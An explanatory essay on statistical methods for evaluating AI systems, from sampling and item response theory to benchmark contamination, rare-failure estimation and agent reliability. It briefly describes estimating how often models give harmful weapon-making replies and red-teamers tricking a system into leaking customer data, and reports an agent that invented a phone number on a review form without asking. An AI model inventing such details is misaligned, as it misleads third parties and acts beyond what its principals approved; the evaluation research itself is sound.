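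The insurer won't know σₕ before it tests. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese language models, first uses 5% of the items in each class to estimate the variances and then allocates the rest. That works with thousands of items but is risky with few. A has a 22% chance of handling three urgent messages in a row correctly. The observed variance would then be zero, and a rule that relied on it would test A on no more urgent messages.

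With unequal numbers, the insurer also needs the weights, because the plain percentage correct on the near-equal test would put B ahead. Any error in the assumed task mix carries over into the weighted average, however many items the insurer tests.

### Grouping similar cases

An evaluator without ready-made classes can look for groups in the items themselves. Hernández-Orallo calls this information-driven sampling. If two exercises are very similar, a result on one largely tells the evaluator what would happen on the other, so it makes sense to spread the test across dissimilar ones. His example describes about 300 exercises by two features, sorts them into five clusters of 60, 20, 70, 110 and 30, and draws ten from each. A result from the cluster of 110 then stands for eleven exercises and a result from the cluster of 20 stands for two. The estimator is the stratified one, with each cluster's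 share of the exercises in place of pₕ. (Survey statisticians use "cluster sampling" for something else, namely drawing a few whole groups and ignoring the rest, which usually makes estimates less precise.)

The method depends on whether the features are related to how well the system performs. Software that groups messages by vocabulary might put "my operation tonight" together with "my operation last spring", even though a system could handle one well and the other badly. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) tested a related method, which repeatedly adds the dataset least like those already chosen. In time-series classification, when the dataset descriptions captured meaningful similarities, this method preserved the ranking of models better than random subsets did. But such a method favors unusual datasets, so it would give a poor estimate of average performance unless the results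 were weighted.

### Looking where failures are likely

When failures are rare, most random items are successes that add little information. *Importance sampling* draws items from a different distribution q, which favours likely failures, and corrects for this by weighting each result by p/q:

$$\hat{\Phi} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\pi, \mu_i)\,\frac{p(\mu_i)}{q(\mu_i)}$$

To estimate a failure rate, the evaluator sets R to 1 for a failure. Suppose a simple filter flags a tenth of the insurer's messages as risky, and A fails on 40% of the flagged messages and 3% of the others, or 6.7% overall. The insurer draws a third of its 200 items from the flagged messages, then counts each failure among them as 0.3 of a failure and every other failure as 1.35. The standard error falls from 1.8 to 1.5 percentage points. But if the filter is useless and A fails on 6.7% of both groups, the standard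 error rises to 2.0. If q gives zero probability to some kind of message on which A fails, the estimate omits those failures, and weighting cannot correct the omission.

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of cases people need to check when the evaluator has a good guide to where the failures are. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested it on six datasets, using proxies such as a classifier's own uncertainty to decide which cases people should check. The paper's method applies importance sampling inside each stratum. For a classifier of handwritten digits that is wrong 1% of the time, 100 checked cases gave about the same precision as 900 random ones. On breast cancer data with 50 checked cases, importance sampling alone was slightly less efficient than random sampling (0.92 times as efficient),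 while the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient. On a second digits dataset, importance sampling alone did better than the combined method. Classifiers produce a score for every prediction, which helps evaluators find doubtful cases, but an insurer testing a customer-service agent may have no guide as good.

### Choosing items by difficulty

An item that every system gets right, or every system gets wrong, can't help to rank them. Test designers have long chosen items by difficulty for this reason, and educational testers do it with *item response theory*, which models the probability that a test-taker of ability θ answers an item correctly. The most common version has three parameters:

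$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The parameter c is the chance of guessing correctly. The difficulty b is the ability at which the probability of a correct answer is halfway between c and 1, and the discrimination a controls how steeply the curve rises there. Hernández-Orallo plots an item with a = 1.5, b = 3 and c = 0.1. A system with ability 0 has an 11% chance of getting it right, compared with 55% at ability 3 and about 96% at ability 5. The item is therefore useful for distinguishing between systems with abilities near 3, but almost useless for telling whether a weak system has an ability of 0 or −1.

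If guessing is impossible, an item provides a²P(1 − P) of information about a system's ability θ, where a is the item's discrimination and P is the system's probability of answering it correctly. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. For equally discriminating items, information is greatest when P is 50%, and 16 items with a P of 50% provide about as much information as 104 with a P of 96%.

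*Adaptive testing* uses this to choose items during the test. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of medical questions, starts with a random item. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of θ and picks the unused item with the most information at that value. For example, if the software starts from a standard bell curve for θ and the system gets an item of difficulty 0 right, the estimate rises to about 0.4 (with a = 1 and no guessing), so the next item should have a difficulty near 0.4. The test ends after a set number of items or, as in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), once the standard error of the estimate falls below a threshold. The best items can change as a system improves. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), the most informative items for one model were very easy at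 the start of its training and very difficult at the end.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites work in which adaptive selection cut the number of items by up to 90%, but notes that someone usually has to calibrate the items first by collecting many other systems' answers to them. The insurer has two systems and a set of messages that no other system has answered, so it lacks the answers needed for calibration.

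A more basic problem is that the formula gives each system one ability, θ, but A is good at billing disputes and bad at urgent messages. If A succeeded on some hard billing disputes, an adaptive test would raise its estimate of θ and so predict more success on urgent messages too. To get expected performance, the evaluator would also have to convert θ into success rates on the messages that customers actually send, and trust the formula to make that conversion correctly.

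### Can part of a benchmark replace the whole?

Agents are expensive to test, so evaluators have a strong incentive to use fewer items. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, the median cost of one run through 50 software repairs was $163, and one run of the GAIA benchmark cost $2,829. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied whether part of a benchmark could rank agents in the same order as the whole, using eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations.

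Ndzomga's preferred rule keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. The alternatives, with the same number of tasks, were a random subset, the easiest tasks, the hardest tasks, a spread across all levels of difficulty, and a "greedy" method that adds whichever task most improves the prediction of full scores. The test always held back the results of the agents whose ranks it was predicting. The rank correlations with the full benchmark were:

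| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Mid-range | Random, mean | Random, worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 77 of 165 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| USACO (contest programming) | 81 of 307 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| SWE-bench, small version | 20 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 27 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
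| CoreBench Hard (reproducing research) | 14 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 86 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 4 of 65 | 0.74 | 0.36 | −0.19 |

Excluding SciCode, which has very few tasks of middling difficulty, the mid-range rule averages 0.94 and never falls below 0.87. The easiest tasks average 0.92, largely because on several benchmarks they are nearly the same tasks the mid-range rule selects. The greedy method averages 0.86 and once fell to 0.56. The hardest tasks did worst, averaging 0.64 in Ndzomga's overall comparison, because they can't distinguish between agents that fail all of them. Spreading tasks across difficulties and choosing them at random both average 0.88 on the seven benchmarks other than SciCode. Ndzomga ranks the spread higher, but that seems to be an artefact, because only the random average includes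 SciCode.

Random subsets fail badly when tasks have little in common. On Online Mind2Web, the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks is only 0.03, so results on a subset barely predict results on the omitted tasks. On Terminal-Bench, where the correlation is 0.30 and each agent tried every task five times, almost any random subset works. The worst random subsets come from 100 draws under each of several test conditions, while the mid-range rule makes only one selection per condition, so comparing them exaggerates the rule's advantage. A bad draw still matters, because an evaluator also draws only once and then, as *HoloCosm* (2026) points out, uses the same subset for every later model. Using a larger subset helps more than using a cleverer selection method. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that a well-known selection method with ten questions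 from MMLU, a general knowledge test, could reliably rank only models that differed by at least 12.5 points. With 500 questions, that fell to 2 points, and random selection did just as well.

The mid-range rule requires results from five to ten earlier agents, and preferably fifteen. It also ranks agents without estimating their success rates. When Ndzomga tried to predict full scores for agents in unfamiliar harnesses, the best methods explained 65% of the variance on average, compared with 90% when the earlier agents included some in the same harness. An insurer that wants to know how many messages a system will mishandle shouldn't drop the easy ones, which make up most of its traffic.

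### When developers or models know the items already

All of these designs assume that the system treats a test item like any other case of its kind. This stops being true once developers know the items. Hernández-Orallo calls the extreme case the "big switch", a program that recognises the exercise and returns a solution its developers built in. A supplier that obtained the insurer's 200 messages could store 200 good replies and score 100%. More often, researchers adjust a method until it suits a familiar benchmark. The score then reflects what they have learnt about the benchmark, and Hernández-Orallo remarks that such tests really evaluate the researchers.

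Language models can be trained on test cases without anyone cheating, because their training data contains much of the public internet. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or verbatim details of the task description for some of that benchmark's software repairs. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

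*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) measured the problem in four *base models*, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other test items that were not in the input. An item counted as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a misspelling of "example", and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions.

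ERNIE had the highest average of the four across 20 benchmarks, at 85.2. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This doesn't prove that ERNIE is the weakest, since it would surely have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them. The method also misses some leaks, since a model may have learnt items that it doesn't recite.

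Matching exact text also misses reworded items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the Olmo 3 models for items that pose the same problem as a benchmark item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP and for 76% of those in CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it had not seen. When duplicates were as rare as in the real data, the gain on unseen items was still 10 to 11 points. Accuracy did not improve on a related benchmark, but this was a weak check because Olmo 3 scored near chance on it. A model can therefore improve on a benchmark,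 including on items that never leaked, without becoming much better at the work the benchmark is supposed to represent.

### Generated, private and sequestered items

One remedy is to generate new items for each test. In *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on those questions, compared with 84.5% for GPT-4o mini, but on 100 new questions it scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%. Test designers can generate items by filling in templates, distorting real cases or having a language model write new ones. Hernández-Orallo notes that it is difficult to produce realistic items and rule out "Frankenstein problems".

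Newly written or newly published material is safer than old material, but *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which regularly collects new text, warns that recent publication doesn't show that a test set is clean. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says contamination is limited in DeepSWE, a software benchmark, because programmers wrote its tasks from scratch. Yet when *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested agents on altered versions of 89 of these tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Familiarity with the originals is a plausible explanation, though some of the altered tasks may simply be harder.

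Private items avoid most of these problems. On Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public software tasks and 14.9% of those taken from private commercial code. This gap too could partly reflect harder code. The insurer's archive is already private, but it can leak through testing. If the insurer sends its messages to a supplier's servers, it should check that the contract forbids the supplier to train on them and keep some messages back for later tests.

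A third party can also hold the data. NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme in July for this purpose. Organisations submit datasets that nobody else can access and a task to perform on them. Developers submit models, which NIST runs on the data in an isolated environment. NIST then publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Developers never receive the test data, and data owners get measurements of leading models without running the tests themselves. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the first three tests cover images from quantum devices (641 trials), human genome variants (10,000) and public safety events (3,000).

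Participation is voluntary, and the programme began with results from a single model. Its first phase will accept very few additional datasets, so an insurer is unlikely to get its own included soon. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Sequestering the test data helps prevent models from being trained on it, but quantum images are still unlike billing disputes.

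### Using the organisation's own records

For most deployers, the best source of test cases is the work they already do. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes how Pinterest evaluates its search engine by sampling real queries by topic and having a language model judge the results, which made it affordable to test enough queries in each topic.

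The insurer could sort last year's messages into its three classes, draw 120, 40 and 40 at random, remove personal details, and have a claims expert write down what an acceptable reply to each must contain. The expert should keep messages that are confusing or have no clear answer, because customers will still send them and a test without them will be too easy. The expert also should not assume that the reply on file is correct, since the insurer's staff make mistakes.

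Even a careful sample from the archive has gaps. It contains nothing from customers who gave up before writing, and few emergencies if people with an emergency usually phone. It can't contain questions about next year's policies. Customers may also write differently once they know that software will answer. For instance, they may send shorter messages or deliberately try to talk it into a refund. The archive also only records how customers responded to human employees. If system A asks a question that the employee didn't, the archive doesn't contain the customer's answer, so the insurer needs a person or another model to play the customer. The insurer can fill some of the other gaps by writing extra items by hand, but it should report the results on those items separately, because it has no records for estimating how often such messages will arrive.

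## What can tests say about a system's worst and best results?

The insurer's lowest and highest task-class scores are both likely to mislead it. Suppose a system has a true success rate of 90% in each of ten task classes, and the insurer tests it on 50 items from each. On average, the lowest of the ten observed rates will be about 83% and the highest about 96%.

### Why observed extremes exaggerate

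Each observed rate is the true rate plus some luck. With 50 items the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 4.2 points, so a few of the ten classes will probably land well away from 90%. Taking the minimum picks out whichever class had the worst luck. If R̄ₕ is the observed mean in class h, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_h \bar{R}_h\right] \le \min_h \mathbb{E}\left[\bar{R}_h\right]$$

and the inequality reverses for the maximum. An average across the classes has no such bias, because good luck in one class tends to offset bad luck in another. The bias grows with the number of classes. With 100 classes of 50 items each, the lowest observed rate would be about 78%. Splitting the work more finely can lower the true worst case, as explained earlier, but it also makes the observed worst case look worse than the true one.

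The bias is small when one class is much worse than the others. System A's 60% on urgent messages is so far below its other scores that this class will nearly always score lowest. System B's true rates are 90%, 88% and 85%, close enough that chance can change which class scores lowest. On a test with about 67 items per class, B's lowest observed score would average roughly 83.5%, or 1.5 points below its true worst rate. The bias therefore lowers the worst-case score more for the system whose performance is more even.

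The insurer can correct for this by holding back a second sample. It uses the first sample to find the lowest-scoring class, then reports that class's score on the second. The luck in the first sample doesn't carry over, so in the ten-class example the second score averages 90%. If the classes really differ, the insurer may pick a class that isn't the worst. The second score therefore tends to lie slightly above the true worst case, while the observed minimum lies below it. The correction takes fairly few extra items, since the insurer needs them only for the class it picked.

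Ranking systems by their best run can give a different order from ranking them by their average. Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *1GC-7RC*, gave seven coding agents seven machine-learning problems, with five runs per agent on each problem and 40 to 120 minutes per run. On four of the seven problems, the agent with the best single run did not have the best average. In forecasting electricity transformer temperatures, Kimi K2.6 had the best single run, with an error of 0.369. Its average error was 0.385, which put it fifth of seven and slightly behind the simple program that every agent received as a starting point (0.384). Its results also varied more than any other agent's on that problem, which gave it a better chance of an outstanding run. Kampa and colleagues use averages for their main ranking to measure typical performance.

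### What a clean test rules out

A test of 300 messages without a single failure is reassuring, but the failure rate could still be about 1%. If the true failure rate is f and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-f) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

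For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, and so

$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 300 clean tests, the upper limit is 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 tests are too few to show it. To bring the limit down to one failure in 10,000, the insurer would need 30,000 clean tests. A single failure in 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

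The tests also have to be independent draws from the work the system will do, and the evaluator has to recognise every failure. With 300 messages from only 30 templates, for instance, the limit could be as high as 10%. If an automatic grader misses a fifth of bad replies, the limit for 300 messages rises from 1% to 1.25%. And if the 300 messages follow the insurer's usual task mix, only 15 of them are urgent, so a clean record leaves a failure rate of up to about 18% on the urgent ones. (The rule of three gives 20% here because the approximation is rough for such a small n.)

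### Measuring the worst of many environments

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) work out how many tests it takes to find which of several kinds of work a system does worst. The system has to work in m *environments*, each with its own distribution of inputs. An environment could be one of the insurer's task classes, or all the messages from one country. The evaluator sees only the system's scores and wants every estimate to be within ε of the true value with high probability.

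Without further assumptions, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to

$$\frac{m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For ten environments and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 10/0.05² = 4,000. The theorem gives a rate of growth without constant factors, but the usual formula gives a similar number. A 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 384 items per environment, or 3,840 in total, when the success rate is near 50%, and about 138 per environment when it is near 90%.

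In the proof, each environment consists of one question, which the system gets wrong either slightly more or slightly less than half the time (60% or 40% when the margin is 5 points). A separate coin toss for each environment decides which, so the evaluator can't use results from one environment to learn about another and has to run enough tests in each to tell 60% from 40%.

An evaluator who cares only about the worst environment might hope to get away with less. Wu and colleagues point out that this is no easier in general. Suppose nine environments have an error rate of 40%, and the tenth, which could be any of them, has either 40% or 60%. The evaluator can't rule out 60% without testing every environment thoroughly. (The paper refers back to its coin-toss construction at this point, but there at least one of ten environments is almost certain to be bad, so an evaluator could simply guess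 the worst case. The example with one hidden bad environment shows why the conclusion is still right.)

This describes the hardest cases. When a system performs much worse in one environment than in the rest, a small first round of tests can reveal it, and the evaluator can use the remaining tests there. After a few dozen items, urgent messages would stand out for System A but not for System B.

The cost also falls when environments overlap, because one test item can then count towards several of them. The evaluator draws items from a single distribution q and weights each result by pᵢ/q for environment i, as in importance sampling. Wu and colleagues measure the overlap by

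$$V = \min_q \max_i \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\left(\frac{p_i(z)}{q(z)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

which is the unevenness of the weights in the worst-served environment, under the best choice of q. They prove that a number of tests proportional to

$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough, where δ is the accepted chance of an error larger than ε in any environment. If all the environments are identical, V is zero. If no two share any inputs, 1 + V equals m and overlap saves nothing.

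Suppose an insurance group operates in 20 countries, where customers send the same three classes of message in different proportions. If the group draws equal numbers from the three classes, no weight pᵢ/q can exceed 3, and 1 + V is at most 3. Apart from the logarithm, 20 countries then need at most three times as many tests as one country would, instead of 20 times as many. Wu and colleagues also prove that some growth with log m is unavoidable, even when the overlap is good.

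All of this assumes that the evaluator knows each environment's distribution exactly. The insurance group would have to know every country's task mix and be right that urgent messages from Portugal resemble those from Poland. If the messages differ, the weights will produce a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### Claims that finite tests cannot certify

Some claims cover every case, for instance that a system adds any two numbers correctly. Wu and colleagues prove that black-box tests can't certify such claims unless the evaluator knows something about how the system can go wrong.

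In their theorem, an input is a string of n bits, so there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. The system may be any logical circuit up to a certain size, and the evaluator wants to estimate how many inputs it fails on, to within M. The evaluator may make T queries, choosing each in light of the earlier answers. If

$$T\,(2M+1) \le 2^{\,n-2}$$

then no method can succeed at least two thirds of the time for every circuit in the family (provided that n is large enough and the permitted circuits aren't too small).

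The proof compares a system that never fails with one that fails only on a single block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, at a random position. For example, suppose the inputs are all pairs of numbers below about a million, which makes 2⁴⁰ or roughly 1.1 trillion additions, and the evaluator tests a million of them. If the block contains about 275,000 pairs, the tests have at most about a one-in-four chance of hitting it. When they miss, the evaluator sees a perfect record for both systems and has to give the same answer for both. Any answer is off by more than M for at least one of them. If the two systems are equally likely, the evaluator is wrong by that much at least ¾ × ½ = 37.5% of the time.

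A system that fails in this way can be simple. A program needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies in the block, so the result holds even for small circuits, and even when the evaluator makes more queries than the number of symbols needed to write out the circuit.

Random testing is still useful despite the theorem. A block of 275,000 pairs in 1.1 trillion is a failure rate of one in four million, and by the rule of three, a million tests without a failure support only the claim that the rate is below three in a million. That might be good enough for a system that receives random additions. The block is a bigger problem when inputs repeat or somebody chooses them, because a customer whose policy number falls inside it will get a wrong answer every time.

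The result would change if the system could make only certain kinds of mistake. Wu and colleagues give the example of *parity functions*, which compute whether the number of ones in certain positions of the input is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a system that computes the wrong one fails on half of them. If the evaluator knows that the system computes some parity function, a few random tests are enough, because each has a 50% chance of exposing the wrong one. Ten tests would miss it only once in 1,024 times.

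Nobody has shown that large neural networks have a property like this. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to neural networks, including transformers, but they prove it only for circuits. Another option is to read the program, since the two comparisons would be visible in the code. The insurer can read the code that enforces its €500 refund limit, but it can't check the model's replies this way.

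### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Rare failures matter more as usage grows. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) warn that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment. Reliably estimating a one-in-100,000 failure rate by plain sampling takes on the order of a million samples, nearly all of which contain no failure. To avoid needing so many, researchers have tried extrapolating from milder cases and steering the sampling towards failures.

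Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate. A query that has never produced a harmful reply may still produce one occasionally, and they call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. Most of the risk usually comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. So they measure the probability p for each query in a small test, convert it to a score

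$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare each one is. Extending the line predicts the riskiest query in a much larger set.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing the harmful reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 will produce the harmful reply one time in ten. A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen no harmful replies.

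Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer deciding on a release. They made up 34% of these forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of just the highest.

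Most of these forecasts concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate directly from the model's word probabilities. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled many replies to each query and looked for a keyword that signals useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test, and attackers who learn from their failures will break that assumption. The largest deployment in the experiments was only about a thousand times the size of the test, so extrapolating to billions of queries relies on a guess that the linear trend continues.

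Steering methods track how much they have favoured failures so that this doesn't distort the estimate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many replies to one prompt and pause them at intervals. At each pause, the software groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in failure, copies those in the groups that seem likely to fail and drops some of the rest. It then adjusts the replies' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

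Suppose 100 unfinished replies each have a weight of 0.01, and five of them look dangerous. The software might replace those five, which have a combined weight of 0.05, with 50 copies of weight 0.001 each, and cut the other 95 down to 50 with a weight of 0.019 each. If ten of the dangerous copies and none of the other replies end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.001 = 1%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the software forms the groups, though poor grouping makes it less precise. In their experiments on safety-related tasks, the method was more efficient and more reliable than plain sampling. The software can use the model's internal activations to judge which replies look dangerous, but an insurer that rents its model can't see them. The estimate also covers only a single prompt, whereas the insurer wants to know about all the messages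 it might receive.

Other methods sample replies from an altered distribution, and these can fail without warning. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered distribution rarely produces some kind of failure that the original model does produce, those failures get enormous weights when they appear, and the estimate may be far too low when they don't. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, reports that one method of searching over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero.

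Finding a failure proves that it exists and helps in fixing it, but gives little information about how often it will occur. Jones and colleagues note that searches can turn up failures too rare ever to matter and miss others because the searchers looked in the wrong place. The insurer could ask specialists to look for messages that trick system B into revealing another customer's claim. Any success would be worth acting on, but the number of successes wouldn't measure how often the system would fail in use.

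### Success at least once, or every time

System A answers 60% of urgent messages well. If it has a 60% chance on each attempt at a message and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

$$1 - (1-0.6)^5 = 1 - 0.4^5 \approx 99\%$$

and the chance of five successes out of five is

$$0.6^5 \approx 8\%$$

*Pass@k* is the probability that a system succeeds at a task at least once in k attempts, and *pass^k* is the probability that it succeeds every time. A report that gives only one of these measures can make the same system look almost perfect or almost useless.

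These figures depend on every message having the same 60% chance. With the same average, different patterns across messages give very different results:

| Success rate on individual messages | Average | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every message | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 90% on half, 30% on the other half | 60% | 92% | 30% |
| 100% on three fifths, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

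The first row is the extreme case. For a given average, differences between messages always bring the two measures closer together. An evaluator who knows only the average therefore can't calculate either measure and has to run each item several times.

The right measure depends on who checks the results. A programmer who can run a test suite on five attempted repairs needs only one that works. An insurance customer sees one reply and may act on it, so extra attempts don't help unless something can reliably pick out a good one. If several customers ask the same question about emergency cover, the insurer will want all of them to get a correct answer.

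The pattern of failures also affects what the insurer can do about them. In the last row of the table, the insurer could identify the two fifths of messages that always fail and send them to staff. It couldn't do this in the first row, where every message is equally likely to fail.

### How reliable are current agents?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of variation in detail across 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. An earlier version, which the Princeton University team summarised in its comment to NIST, covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. The later version is the better source, partly because it corrects a mistake in how the earlier one calculated consistency.

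The agents worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the team used only the 26 of its 50 tasks in which earlier researchers had found no errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team then reworded the instructions, made a fifth of tool calls fail, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

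The twelve metrics fall into four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score |
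| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Over about two years of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcomes remained inconsistent for all the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

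Most models handled tool failures and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the instructions were merely reworded. A good test for the insurer would therefore include the same urgent question in several phrasings. Recent models, especially Anthropic's, were better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they were no better than older models at telling which tasks they had failed. An insurer that wants to pass the system's least confident replies to its staff should first check that those replies are more likely to be bad.

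Newer models also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a high average.

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the paper defines consistency. For a task on which an agent succeeds in a share p̂ of its runs, the consistency score is

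$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

The consistency score is 1 if an agent succeeds in all five runs of a task or fails in all five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. This deliberately separates consistency from accuracy, but it also gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails. As models improve, many tasks move from "always fails" to "sometimes succeeds", which lowers consistency even though users are better off. That could help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

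They also answer the objection that a sufficiently accurate model would be reliable anyway. They say this is true of a model that never fails, but current models are far from that, and two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. This reply is fair, and the 60% example shows how different the failures can be. For a buyer, however, the separate metrics are more useful than the overall score, which weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally regardless of the buyer's needs.

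The results have other limits. The team used one harness per benchmark, and a language model judged the rule violations. The team also set the temperature to zero where the models allowed it, which removes one source of randomness and may make agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use. The 26 customer-service tasks are too few to show small differences between models.

### When the best case is the right question

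A criminal who wants a model's help to break into a computer network can write careful instructions, supply good tools and try again after each failure. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attacker can tell when it has worked, 500 independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities therefore try to find out what a system can do under favourable conditions, including several attempts.

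One genuine success proves that a system can do a task, but repeated failures show only that it didn't do it with the instructions, tools and budgets it was given. By the rule of three, 30 failures in 30 attempts are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 10% under the same conditions, and a better harness could raise that rate further. A developer who says that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore has to show that the testers tried hard to elicit it.

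Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks are badly suited to finding the upper limit of what a system can do. Two of them, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, don't routinely overstate what AI can do. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect it to change society gradually. The team argues that evaluators need large samples only to estimate average performance, and that to find the upper limit they should spend the money on a few long and difficult tasks instead. Benchmarks also count a system as failing when an incidental obstacle stops it, such as a website's test for blocking automated visitors.

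One proposal is to use *open-world evaluations*, in which an agent works on a long, realistic task. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and experts read the records of what it did. These evaluations are meant to give early warning, because what an agent can do today with expert help and a large budget may soon be cheap and routine.

In Kapoor and colleagues' first experiment, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these to Apple's rules or a software crash. People intervened the other time because the agent had forgotten where to find login details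 it had already received.

The record includes details that a result of "published: yes" would have left out. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's review form without asking anyone. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. Development and submission cost $25, while checking whether Apple had replied cost about $975. Partway through the wait, the agent reorganised the checks without being asked and cut their cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

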